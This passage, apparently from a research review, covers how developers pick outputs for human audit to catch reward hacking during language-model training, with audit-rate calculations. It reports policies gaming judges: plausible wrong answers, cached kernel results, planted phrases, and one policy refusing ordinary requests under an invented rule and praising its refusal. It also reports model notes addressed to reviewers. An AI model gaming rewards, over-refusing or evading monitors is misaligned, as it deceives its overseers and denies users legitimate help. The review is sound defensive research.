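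The human labels also came from the original datasets rather than from new reviews, and a reward model trained on all of those labels had already reversed 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in the other. This probably favours a method that relies on reward models. The answers were fixed in advance, so no policy was learning to fool the labeller. The 6–7% figure is therefore encouraging for cleaning a dataset, but it does not establish an audit rate for a training loop.

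Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested targeting inside a training loop in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They used a fast reward model to compare pairs of answers and sent the uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate reasoning model. The extra checks came from this model, not from people.

They measure uncertainty by how far a comparison lies from the reward model's training data, rather than by how close the model's prediction is to 50:50. A prediction near 50:50 may mean that the two answers are equally good, in which case even a perfect judge can't pick a winner and an extra check achieves little. An unfamiliar comparison is a better candidate for checking, because a stronger judge may have information that the reward model lacks. For the same reason, a developer should not spend much of the human review budget on outputs that reviewers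 would disagree about.

On RM-Bench, a difficult test for reward models, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 27% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% for sending the same number at random. The benefit was smaller and less consistent in training. When about 18% of comparisons were sent to DeepSeek-R1 based on uncertainty, the trained policy won 29.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.5% for random selection and 28.1% for the reward model alone. But when about 6% were sent at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than when none were sent. This suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the advantage of selecting by uncertainty.

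### Where random selection does as well

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, re-examined a published method that chooses which items people label by using an equal mixture of two rules. One rule favours items on which a predictive model is uncertain, and the other gives every item the same chance of selection. When Sfyraki and Wang reran the method's public code on data from a post-election survey, uniform selection alone produced slightly narrower confidence intervals than the mixture. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, uniform selection was comparable to the mixture and often better.

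An unreliable estimate of uncertainty is one plausible cause, though Sfyraki and Wang suspect it isn't the only one. They also prove that one learning rule, which sets the labelling rate without looking at the current item, ends up at the highest rate the budget allows. But the theorem covers only rules that ignore the item, so it leaves open whether a good signal would help. The experiments provide stronger evidence, showing that a reasonable-looking signal may not be good enough.

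Landesberg provides a clearer example of errors that are unevenly spread but hard to predict. The task was to use a limited number of trusted labels to estimate how much a judge improved the choice among four answers. With labels for a quarter of the prompts, selecting those where labels would help most, if they were known perfectly, would have reduced the estimate's variance by 45% compared with random selection. Favouring prompts with a low score margin increased it by 20%. With labels for half the prompts, low-margin selection doubled the variance. The spread in the judge's scores explained only 2.5% of the variation in the squared errors that the labels had to correct. Landesberg recommends uniform selection for this kind of estimate.

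A developer can run a similar test before relying on a signal by reviewing a random sample, comparing the error rates of outputs with high and low values of the signal, and calculating the factor (E√u)²/E(u) from those rates. A factor of 0.93, like the one calculated from Kohli's data, hardly justifies running nine judges. The developer will need to repeat the test because the policy's errors change during training.

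### Judges share their mistakes

A panel is useful for selecting reviews only if its members make different mistakes. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

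effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For n = 10, the result is 10/2.85, or about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is 4.9. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

Stronger judges may be worse in this respect. Hossain and colleagues also tested three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

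Combining strong and weak models worked better. The correlation between a frontier judge's errors and an open-weight judge's errors was only 0.07, and a panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges from different companies. That matters little if the panel only selects outputs for review, but false alarms matter because each one uses up a review. The open-weight judges were right on about 66% of pairs when they compared the answers directly, so a typical one must disagree with a 92%-accurate frontier judge on at least 26% of pairs. The weaker judge would be wrong in most of those disagreements.

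When a judge is confidently wrong, other judges may make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a cheap classifier-like judge that returns probabilities but no explanation, on benchmarks with human labels. On most of the tests that used graded scales, Jev's confidence helped rank its verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. But when Jev was confidently wrong, language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the uncertainty cutoff chosen in hindsight.

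A human reviewer would probably repeat fewer of Jev's mistakes than another model does. Human review would improve the verdicts that Jev passes on, but Jev's confident errors would still never reach a person.

### Exploits that no judge disputes

Except for the routing experiment's training runs, all of this evidence comes from judges that a policy wasn't trained to satisfy. Self-play is a harder test of disagreement as a signal. Zhou had three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, grade the policy's answers to the 1,319 grade-school problems. Before self-play, the judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers. Afterwards, they unanimously accepted 65% on average across three runs, and 55% in the lowest. A rule that sends people only disputed outputs would have missed all of these errors.

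The outputs that the panel did dispute were not much more suspicious. In the 55% run, the published error rates imply the following for answers that the Qwen judge accepted, where "disputed" means that the Llama or Gemma judge rejected the answer:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors that the panel disputed | 33% | 39% |
| Accepted correct answers that the panel disputed | 22% | 34% |
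| Hacked share of disputed answers | 79% | 81% |
| Hacked share of undisputed answers | 69% | 77% |

After self-play, 100 reviews of disputed answers would find about 81 errors, and 100 reviews of undisputed ones would find about 77. The square-root rule would set almost the same review rate for both groups. Most of the disputes came from the Llama judge, which also rejected 35% of correct answers. A developer who treated unanimous acceptance as safe would have missed 61% of the accepted errors. A handful of random reviews would still have revealed the problem, because more than three quarters of the accepted answers were wrong. A rarer exploit that as many judges accepted would be harder to notice.

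Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the three judges' chances of accepting it, which all rise with s. Even if the judges decide independently once s is fixed, their chance of unanimously accepting a wrong answer is

E(q₁q₂q₃) ≥ E(q₁) × E(q₂) × E(q₃)

because the answers that fool one judge tend to fool the others too.

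Training then makes the wrong answers more plausible, which raises all three judges' chances of accepting them. If each judge independently accepts an answer with probability q, the panel disagrees with probability 1 − q³ − (1 − q)³. That is 75% when q is 0.5 but only 14% when q is 0.95. Repeated verdicts from one judge have the same weakness. Five independent verdicts all agree only 9% of the time when the chance of acceptance is 0.6, but 77% of the time when it is 0.95. Rewarding a policy for each acceptance favors answers with the higher chance, so training can reduce disagreement even if the policy has no information that a developer is monitoring it.

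Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this. Zhou proves that under these assumptions, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the false-positive rate of a majority vote, a unanimity rule or any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never counts against an output. A low error correlation before training wouldn't have given much protection either. If the three judges had made their errors independently after self-play, they would still have unanimously accepted about 497 wrong answers, compared with the actual 581, so most of these errors came from the individual judges' high acceptance rates.

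When Zhou trained the policy to satisfy all three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false-positive rate of a larger Qwen judge that was not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge left out of the reward will reject wrong answers that the other judges accept.

The argument assumes that the judges all respond to the same kind of plausibility, which may be less true for some tasks. When Zhou had three judges examine programs from a policy that had not been trained against those judges, all three accepted only 16% of the wrong programs, though this was still 2.4 times the rate expected from independent judges.

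### A judge that answers first

Disagreement between judges is useful only if one of them can reach its verdict in a different way. Zhou's method provides such a judge by making it write its own answer before comparing, which cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012. The method also worked for a Llama judge, with a false-positive rate of 0.035.

If the judge works out its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% for Zhou's Qwen judge. Under the recompute prompt, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so even if the judge appeared to check the problem, the answer it was shown had influenced its working.

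Zhou also ran a stricter version on the full test set, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. After self-play, this independent judge accepted 1.0% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Suppose a developer had used it only to choose answers for human review, sending people every answer that the ordinary judge accepted but the independent one rejected. Zhou's rates imply that reviewers would have received at least 98% of the wrong answers the ordinary judge accepted, and that about 99% of the answers they received would have been wrong. At most about 4% of the remaining accepted answers would have been wrong, compared with 77% of those that the three-family panel left undisputed.

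With a judge this accurate, the developer hardly needs people to settle the disputes. She could use the independent verdict as the reward. When Zhou did this, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Human review helps more when the judge solves a task less reliably, because a mismatch then shows only that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and a person can find out which.

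Answering first helps only if the judge is reasonably capable. Zhou had judges pick their favourite of 16 programs for programming problems, with hidden unit tests as the trusted check. Answering first reduced the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

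Summaries are harder to compare. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, so a difference between the judge's summary and the policy's is weak evidence that either is wrong. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a marking scheme or a set of executable tests before they see the output, but leaves this for future work. For open-ended tasks, a developer who uses disagreement to choose which outputs to review will still need to review some at random, including some that every judge accepts.

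## Reviewing unusually high rewards

Training favours exploits because they earn high rewards, so the highest-scoring outputs are a natural place to look for them, even when every judge accepts them. Selecting these outputs needs no second judge because the training log already contains the scores. But this method works only when exploits score higher than good answers, which is often not the case.

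### Why high scores contain judge error

An output's score is its true quality plus the judge's error. An output may score very highly because it is very good, because the judge overrated it, or both. Outputs chosen for their high scores therefore tend to be overrated, even if the judge is right on average.

Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1 across outputs, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are independent and normally distributed. For an output that scores s above average,

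expected error = s × 0.5² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.2s

If an output scores 3 above average, we expect 0.6 of that to be error and 2.4 to be real quality, so the output is overrated but still excellent. In this well-behaved case, quality keeps rising with the score, so top scores are a poor place to look for failures.

Selecting outputs with high scores may not raise average quality if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider outputs that score above a threshold, with quality and error independent. They prove that the average quality of these outputs falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises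 without limit.

A rare exploit can have a similar effect over a realistic range of scores. Suppose one output in 1,000 in the earlier example contains an exploit that adds 4 to its score. About three quarters of the outputs scoring more than 4 above average would then contain the exploit. In a batch of 10,000, about seven outputs would score that high, and people reading them would find about five of the ten exploits. If they read seven outputs chosen at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding even one.

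Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two open reward models, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. This is only mildly reassuring, because the text came from random tokens or an ordinary chat model, not from a policy trained to raise those scores, and Kwa and colleagues think error and quality are probably not independent in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already shown that as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, its score from a "gold" model that stands in for people first rises and then falls.

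Judging errors among the highest-scoring outputs also do more damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses training that penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. The ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, the factor for an output scored 0.95 is about nine times the factor for one scored 0.5. In the paper's calculations, a judge that ranked the top 10% of outputs correctly and misgraded the rest still gave nearly ideal results after moderate training, but the policy's win rate eventually collapsed when the judge reversed the order of the best outputs.

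Collecting more data to train the judge is a slow remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The paper's experiments, which used a large reward model in place of people, fitted that rule closely.

### The highest scores overall

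The simplest rule is to sort a batch by reward and send the top slice, such as the top 1%, to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the prompt, the output and the score, and decides whether the output deserves that score.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a review of this kind. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, was evaluating finished models on long programming and research tasks, not training them, and it scored most of these tasks with code. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, its staff manually inspected runs with unusually high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every run in those families and found far more. Many of the extra cases were failed attempts that had not produced a high score. A developer would want to know about failed attempts too, because they show which tricks the policy is trying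 before training starts to reward them.

METR also compared the high-score rule with a language model prompted to look for cheating, using runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule caught three of the five known cases and the model caught four; they had two cases in common. There may have been others that neither method caught. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose runs for people to read.

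METR has since built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts for testing such monitors. It contains 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which nobody had told the model to cheat. Staff and contractors found the natural examples by labelling transcripts by hand, searching for keywords such as "hack" and "exploit", and investigating anomalous scores, with some help from automatic classification. A person reviewed every example before METR added it.

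Because of this selection, METR warns that the frequency of the labels is not a meaningful estimate of how often models cheat. Another 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, but nobody has reviewed them thoroughly, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 mislabelled transcripts, compared with 171 confirmed natural examples of all the behaviours in the dataset, so even a search that combines several methods can miss most cases.

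The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad transcripts while flagging 5% of the benign ones. Suppose a monitor with 85% detection and the same 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are exploits. It flags 85 exploits and 495 honest outputs, so about 15% of the flagged outputs are exploits. That is about 15 times the rate in a random sample, but reviewers would still spend most of their time on honest outputs.

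### High scores for a hard prompt

Ranking all outputs together by score favours easy prompts. Suppose answers to an easy prompt average 8.8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and answers to a hard one average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A 9.4 on the easy prompt is 1.5 standard deviations above average, while an 8.2 on the hard prompt is 3.5 above. The overall ranking puts the 9.4 first, even though the 8.2 is more unusual.

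The developer can calculate this for every output:

surprise = (score − usual score for the prompt) / usual standard deviation

The reviewer should see the output next to a few typical answers to the same prompt, which makes an unearned jump in score easier to spot. The usual score should come from an earlier version of the policy. If it comes from the current group of answers, an exploit that appears in all eight raises the average and hides itself. (Selection by advantage within a group is a different rule, based on the effect on training.)

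Some tasks have a known limit that no honest answer can beat. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write fast programs for graphics chips. For each of 235 problems, they calculated the shortest possible running time from the amount of computation and data involved and the chip's peak speeds. They flag any measured time below that limit for an audit, because either the calculation is wrong or the agent cheated. Some agents hid work from the timer, or stored an answer during the correctness test and returned it during the timed runs.

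The full set of checks, which included tests for tampering and a language-model judge, flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking, so that figure is not the detection rate of the speed limit alone. The limit alone would miss a modest cheat because, as Lin and colleagues note, a program can run ten times as fast as the reference version and still take more than ten times the theoretical minimum. Most tasks that need a model judge, such as writing an essay, have no calculable limit.

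### Sudden jumps in a task's reward

When the policy discovers an exploit, the average reward for one kind of task may jump. The developer compares the recent average with an earlier one and flags changes too large to be chance. The reviewer then reads outputs from before and after the jump to see what changed.

The comparison needs enough outputs to be reliable. If a task has eight outputs per step and their rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between one step's average and the next has a standard deviation of 1. A one-point jump would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Averaging over ten steps on each side cuts that standard deviation to about 0.32 and makes the jump clear, but the developer has to wait ten steps to see it.

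*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports implausibly large speedups from programs that could compute a result once and return the stored copy while still passing the correctness checks. But genuine improvements can look suspicious too. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 453 programs that had beaten a standard implementation. Two language-model judges both flagged six of them, and manual review found that two of the six used legitimate optimizations. A reviewer may need to know the field well to distinguish legitimate optimizations from cheating.

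Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that comparing outputs over time also works better than reading them in isolation. In rubric-based training, the judge scores an output against a list of written criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on such scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output contained a planted feature. They tested four features (particular words, a blessing phrase, self-praise and a particular format), each on one dataset for following instructions and another for health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

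Wang and colleagues had planted the exploits, so they could estimate when each one began. They set the start at the point where the bonus had clearly separated the reward from the original rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. They then gave a language-model agent the training logs, without the bonus or the separate rubric scores. The agent compared early and late outputs, proposed a possible exploit, counted how often it occurred, narrowed down when it began and checked high-reward examples. For comparison, a simpler monitor judged the outputs step by step.

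| Planted feature and dataset | Estimated onset (training step) | Agent's answer | Simple monitor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words, health | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Blessing phrase, health | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | missed |

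The agent found all six exploits and placed five of them within 16 steps of the estimated onset. The simple monitor missed three, and showing it the rewards did not help. No people took part in the detection, but a reviewer could work the same way. The comparison covers only runs with exploits, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had the later outputs, which a developer in the middle of a run does not.

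A rule that flags sudden jumps can miss an exploit that grows slowly. In most of these runs, use of the planted feature grew quickly after onset, but the format exploit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the outputs that Wang and colleagues tracked. If the developer keeps updating the baseline, it rises with each small increase. The developer can avoid this by saving some outputs from the start of the run for comparison, although the policy's real improvements will then stand out as well.

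### High rewards with unusual features

The reward is more informative when the developer combines it with another feature of the output. For example, the developer can flag high-reward outputs that are much longer than earlier answers to similar prompts, or count words and phrases that have become more common among high-reward outputs. The reviewer sees the flagged feature and checks whether it contributes to the answer or only raises the judge's score.

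These rules find only features that somebody thought to measure. In one experiment in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training raised the average answer length from 142 to 341 tokens, so unusual length would be a good clue. It would have been misleading in Zhou's self-play experiment, where the convincing wrong answers were shorter than before.

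The judge's internal activity may reveal more than the text. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps mainly what matters for human preferences. They recorded the average μ and covariance Σ of these lists for answers written before reinforcement learning. For a new answer with list s, the distance from normal is

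D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

This distance, called the Mahalanobis distance (D), accounts for how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. If the lists are normally distributed, D² follows a known distribution, so the developer can flag answers whose D² is so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time. Answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets.

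This threshold flags about 100 of every 10,000 answers even if nothing is wrong, and a policy that has learned something useful may also write unusual answers. Miao and colleagues did not see the same pattern in a standard reward model, so the method depends on the special one. The labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, so an exploit it did not recognize would have counted as normal.

Beigi and colleagues trained a detector, which they call an auditor, on the internal activity of a fixed reward model. They trained a second model, the hacker, to earn high rewards while escaping the auditor, and used its outputs to keep improving the auditor. They then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85:

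| Signal | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Beigi and colleagues had chosen these two groups to have similar rewards, so the reward was useless for telling them apart. The auditor separated them well, with error rates between 4% and 9% across three kinds of exploit: flattering the user, padding answers and gaming code tests. In another test, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 82% of the time on average, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the examples. It also transferred poorly to some new exploits. An auditor trained on flattery ranked code-test exploits correctly 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

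Beigi and colleagues used the auditor to reduce the reward of suspicious answers, not to choose which answers people review. For a Llama policy, this cut the rate of gaming code tests, as classified by GPT-4, from 56.9% to 18.4%. A developer could instead send reviewers the high-reward answers that the auditor flags and leave the automatic reward unchanged. That would put less pressure on the policy to evade the auditor. METR warns that penalizing whatever a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Some pressure to evade the auditor remains if reviewers correct only flagged answers.

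### When many outputs share the top score

An accept/reject judge gives every accepted output a reward of 1, so no reward is unusually high enough to single out for review. METR had this problem with its other main set of tasks, where many scores were pass/fail and none could exceed 1, so it used a language-model monitor there. With a model judge, the developer can sometimes recover a finer score from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for a 0-to-9 scale by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. If a judge assigns a probability of 70% to a 9 and 30% to an 8, the reward is 8.7.

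Finer scores did not prevent saturation. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained eventually earned almost the maximum score from their judges. The reference judge, a stronger model called gpt-oss-120b, rated the policies worse as training went on if their judges gave scores without reasoning first. When the judges reasoned first, the reference judge's ratings rose too, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

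Liu and colleagues found out why by reading more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy consistently refused the user's request, invented a rule that prohibited it, added a fake marker for the end of the response and then praised its own refusal. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

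By then, the exploit was so common that any handful of reviews would have exposed it, whether chosen by score or at random. Reviewing the top-scoring outputs would have been more useful earlier, when the exploit was still rare and most outputs scored lower. A developer who waits until rewards level off to review the top scores loses most of the advantage of choosing reviews by score.

Exploits are harder to find when good outputs also get the top score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy first learned the tricks that fitted most easily into good answers. Particular words and blessing phrases appeared in good answers about as often as in bad ones, and the policy exploited them within about 120 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers and took more than 450 steps. A reviewer who reads the top-scoring answers soon after an early exploit appears may therefore see many good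 answers that contain the trick.

Reviewers can also miss the problem if they only repeat the judge's checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared strong judges that used the rubric with strong judges that rated answers as a whole. The rubric judges preferred the trained policy, while the others preferred the model it started from. The policy's gains were concentrated in criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness. Reviewers should therefore decide whether a top-scoring answer is good overall before they look at the rubric.

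### Estimating the error rate as well

The error rate among the top-scoring outputs isn't a good estimate of the rate across all accepted outputs. Reviewing a random sample of the other outputs as well fixes this. Suppose a judge has accepted 10,000 outputs. People review the 100 with the highest scores and find 60 errors, then review 200 of the other 9,900 at random and find 4. The second sample suggests an error rate of 2% among those 9,900, or about 198 errors. The estimated error rate across all 10,000 is therefore (60 + 198)/10,000, or 2.6%. Pooling the reviews would give 64/300, or 21%. From the random sample, reviewers can also estimate that about three quarters of the errors are outside the top 100.

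## What audit rate catches exploitation in time

Reviewers can look in the right place and still find an exploit too late. A developer catches an exploit *in time* if she can act before it dominates training, so she needs

wait for a sighting + reviewers' turnaround < time until the exploit dominates

A higher audit rate shortens the wait until an output containing the exploit is picked for review, but not the turnaround after that, which covers the queue, the reading and the decision about what to do.

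The deadline for catching an exploit depends on when it counts as dominating. Lyu and colleagues put the onset of exploitation at a sustained rise of five percentage points, while other researchers wait until half of all outputs are hacks. The choice matters a lot for a slow exploit. When Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds, the onset of their planted format exploit ranged from step 301 to step 443, while the onset for the blessing phrase ranged only from step 68 to step 79.

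A typical 300-step run in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues took 4.8 hours, or just under a minute per step, so labels that reviewers returned the next morning would have arrived after the run had finished. A developer with runs this short has to either pause training until the labels arrive or save checkpoints and return to an earlier one if the reviewers find exploitation.

### The chance of at least one sighting

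Suppose the judge accepts M outputs containing the exploit before the deadline, and each accepted output has the same chance r of review. One such output escapes review with probability 1 − r, and all M escape with probability (1 − r)^M. Therefore

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − r)^M

If the exploit earns 100 rewards, an audit rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of seeing it and a rate of 3% gives 95%. For a 95% chance, the same shortcut as for a run of clean reviews gives the rate:

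r ≈ 3/M

This assumes that reviewers always recognize the exploit. If they recognize it half the time, the developer needs about twice the rate. She is also less likely to catch an exploit if reviewers read whole groups of answers, because exploits tend to cluster. Suppose the 100 exploits come in 25 groups of four. Reviewing 3% of the groups takes about as much reading as reviewing 3% of single outputs, but the chance of seeing at least one exploit drops from 95% to 53%.

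The turnaround reduces M, since a sighting helps only if the developer still has time to act on it. If half of the 100 exploits appear too late, she needs an audit rate of about 6%.

### How many rewards an exploit collects first

The formula is useful only with a realistic value of M. The best evidence for that value comes from the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges. They planted tricks in 33 runs and kept the other three as controls.

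They wanted to predict which trick the policy would exploit first. Their predictor, *exposure*, is the number of rewards that a trick should earn per training step at the start:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs using the trick × judge's acceptance rate for the trick

In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy used one trick in 2.1% of answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted uses per step. The policy used a second trick in only 0.6% of answers, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first trick at step 60.

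Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one that the policy used most often came first in only two. Exposure also predicted the right trick in six more runs, where Lyu and colleagues planted two tricks chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions.

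A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. Two closely related judges scored 97.9% and 93.3%, yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the tricks that this policy used.

Exposure also roughly predicts the onset of exploitation, which sets a deadline for catching it. In the main runs, the onset step was close to 280 divided by the exposure. For the trick with an exposure of 3.3, that predicts an onset around step 82, with a 90% prediction window from step 44 to step 153. The window is wide, and the onset came before its centre in all six two-trick runs, so a developer should plan for an onset near the early end.

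Lyu and colleagues did not study human review, but their results can be used to estimate an audit rate. Each exploited trick earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. To have a 95% chance of seeing a trick at least once before onset, reviewers would need to audit about 3/M of the accepted answers, where M is the number of rewards the trick earned by then. That is about 1.3% for the trick with 234 rewards and 0.4% for the one with 804. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, or some 50 per step, so even the higher rate averages less than one review per step.

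These rates are close to a best case. They come from one small policy and from tricks that researchers planted, and they assume a perfect reviewer with no turnaround. One sighting is also not yet an alarm. A reviewer who sees a single wrong answer usually has no reason to think it is more than an ordinary mistake. If she needs to see the trick several times before she recognizes a pattern, the rate goes up:

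| Sightings needed before onset, with 95% chance | Audit rate if the exploit earns 804 rewards | Audit rate if it earns 234 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 3.9% |

The percentages may not apply to larger batches either. A training update averages over the batch, so with ten times as many outputs per step, an exploit would probably need about ten times as many rewards to spread. The required audit rate would then fall to a tenth of its value, but the number of reviews per step would stay the same, so reviews per step is the safer unit for planning.

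Review has to continue after it catches the first trick. In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had originally come first. Another trick took off in each run, only 10 steps later than the first one originally had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### An exploit that doubles

Exploits spread because training reinforces them, so most of an exploit's rewards arrive shortly before onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how fast an exploit can spread. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories and secretly rewarded one word, using a program rather than a model judge to detect it.

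One word appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them by step 18. Another that started at 0.31% took 45 steps to reach half, and a third that started at 0.16% had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. On average, their shares doubled about every 4, 6 and 12 steps respectively. The starting frequencies are rough, since a single occurrence in 640 stories would give 0.16%. Still, Prime Intellect found that rarer words took longer to exploit, but that no starting frequency was low enough to prevent it.

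Now suppose that an exploit makes up 0.1% of accepted outputs at step 0 and its share doubles every 10 steps. With R random reviews per step, the expected number of sightings by step t is

R × 0.001 × (1 + 2^(1/10) + 2^(2/10) + … + 2^(t/10))

The total number of expected sightings reaches three at step 54 with 5 reviews per step, and at step 35 with 20. Three expected sightings give a 95% chance of at least one, because the chance of seeing none is about e⁻³, or 5%.

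| Reviews per step | Even chance of a sighting by step | 95% chance by step | Exploit's share at that step | Exploit's share 20 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 54 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 20 | 18 | 35 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 80 | 6 | 18 | 0.35% | 1.4% |

If the doubling continued, the exploit would pass 5% of accepted outputs at about step 56 and 50% at about step 90. So five reviews per step would probably reveal it just before it reached 5%, leaving no time for a slow response.

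Quadrupling the number of reviews per step brings the 95% point forward by only 17 to 19 steps, or a little less than two doublings. The last column shows that a 20-step turnaround undoes most of that gain. A developer with 20 reviews per step and a 20-step turnaround responds when the exploit's share is 4.5%, about the same share as with 5 reviews per step and no delay. If the queue is long, she may gain more by shortening it than by selecting more outputs for review.

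### Turnaround in practice

AI companies have published few figures on turnaround, but their accounts of particular incidents suggest that most of the delay can come after the first sighting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company rolled back three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was padding replies with caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company lost only those three days of training because it had a saved version from before the behaviour appeared.

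Anthropic also describes two failures that a higher audit rate would not have fixed. Its automatic monitors flagged training environments faster than people could review them. In some cases, reviewers also dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. In April, the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking.

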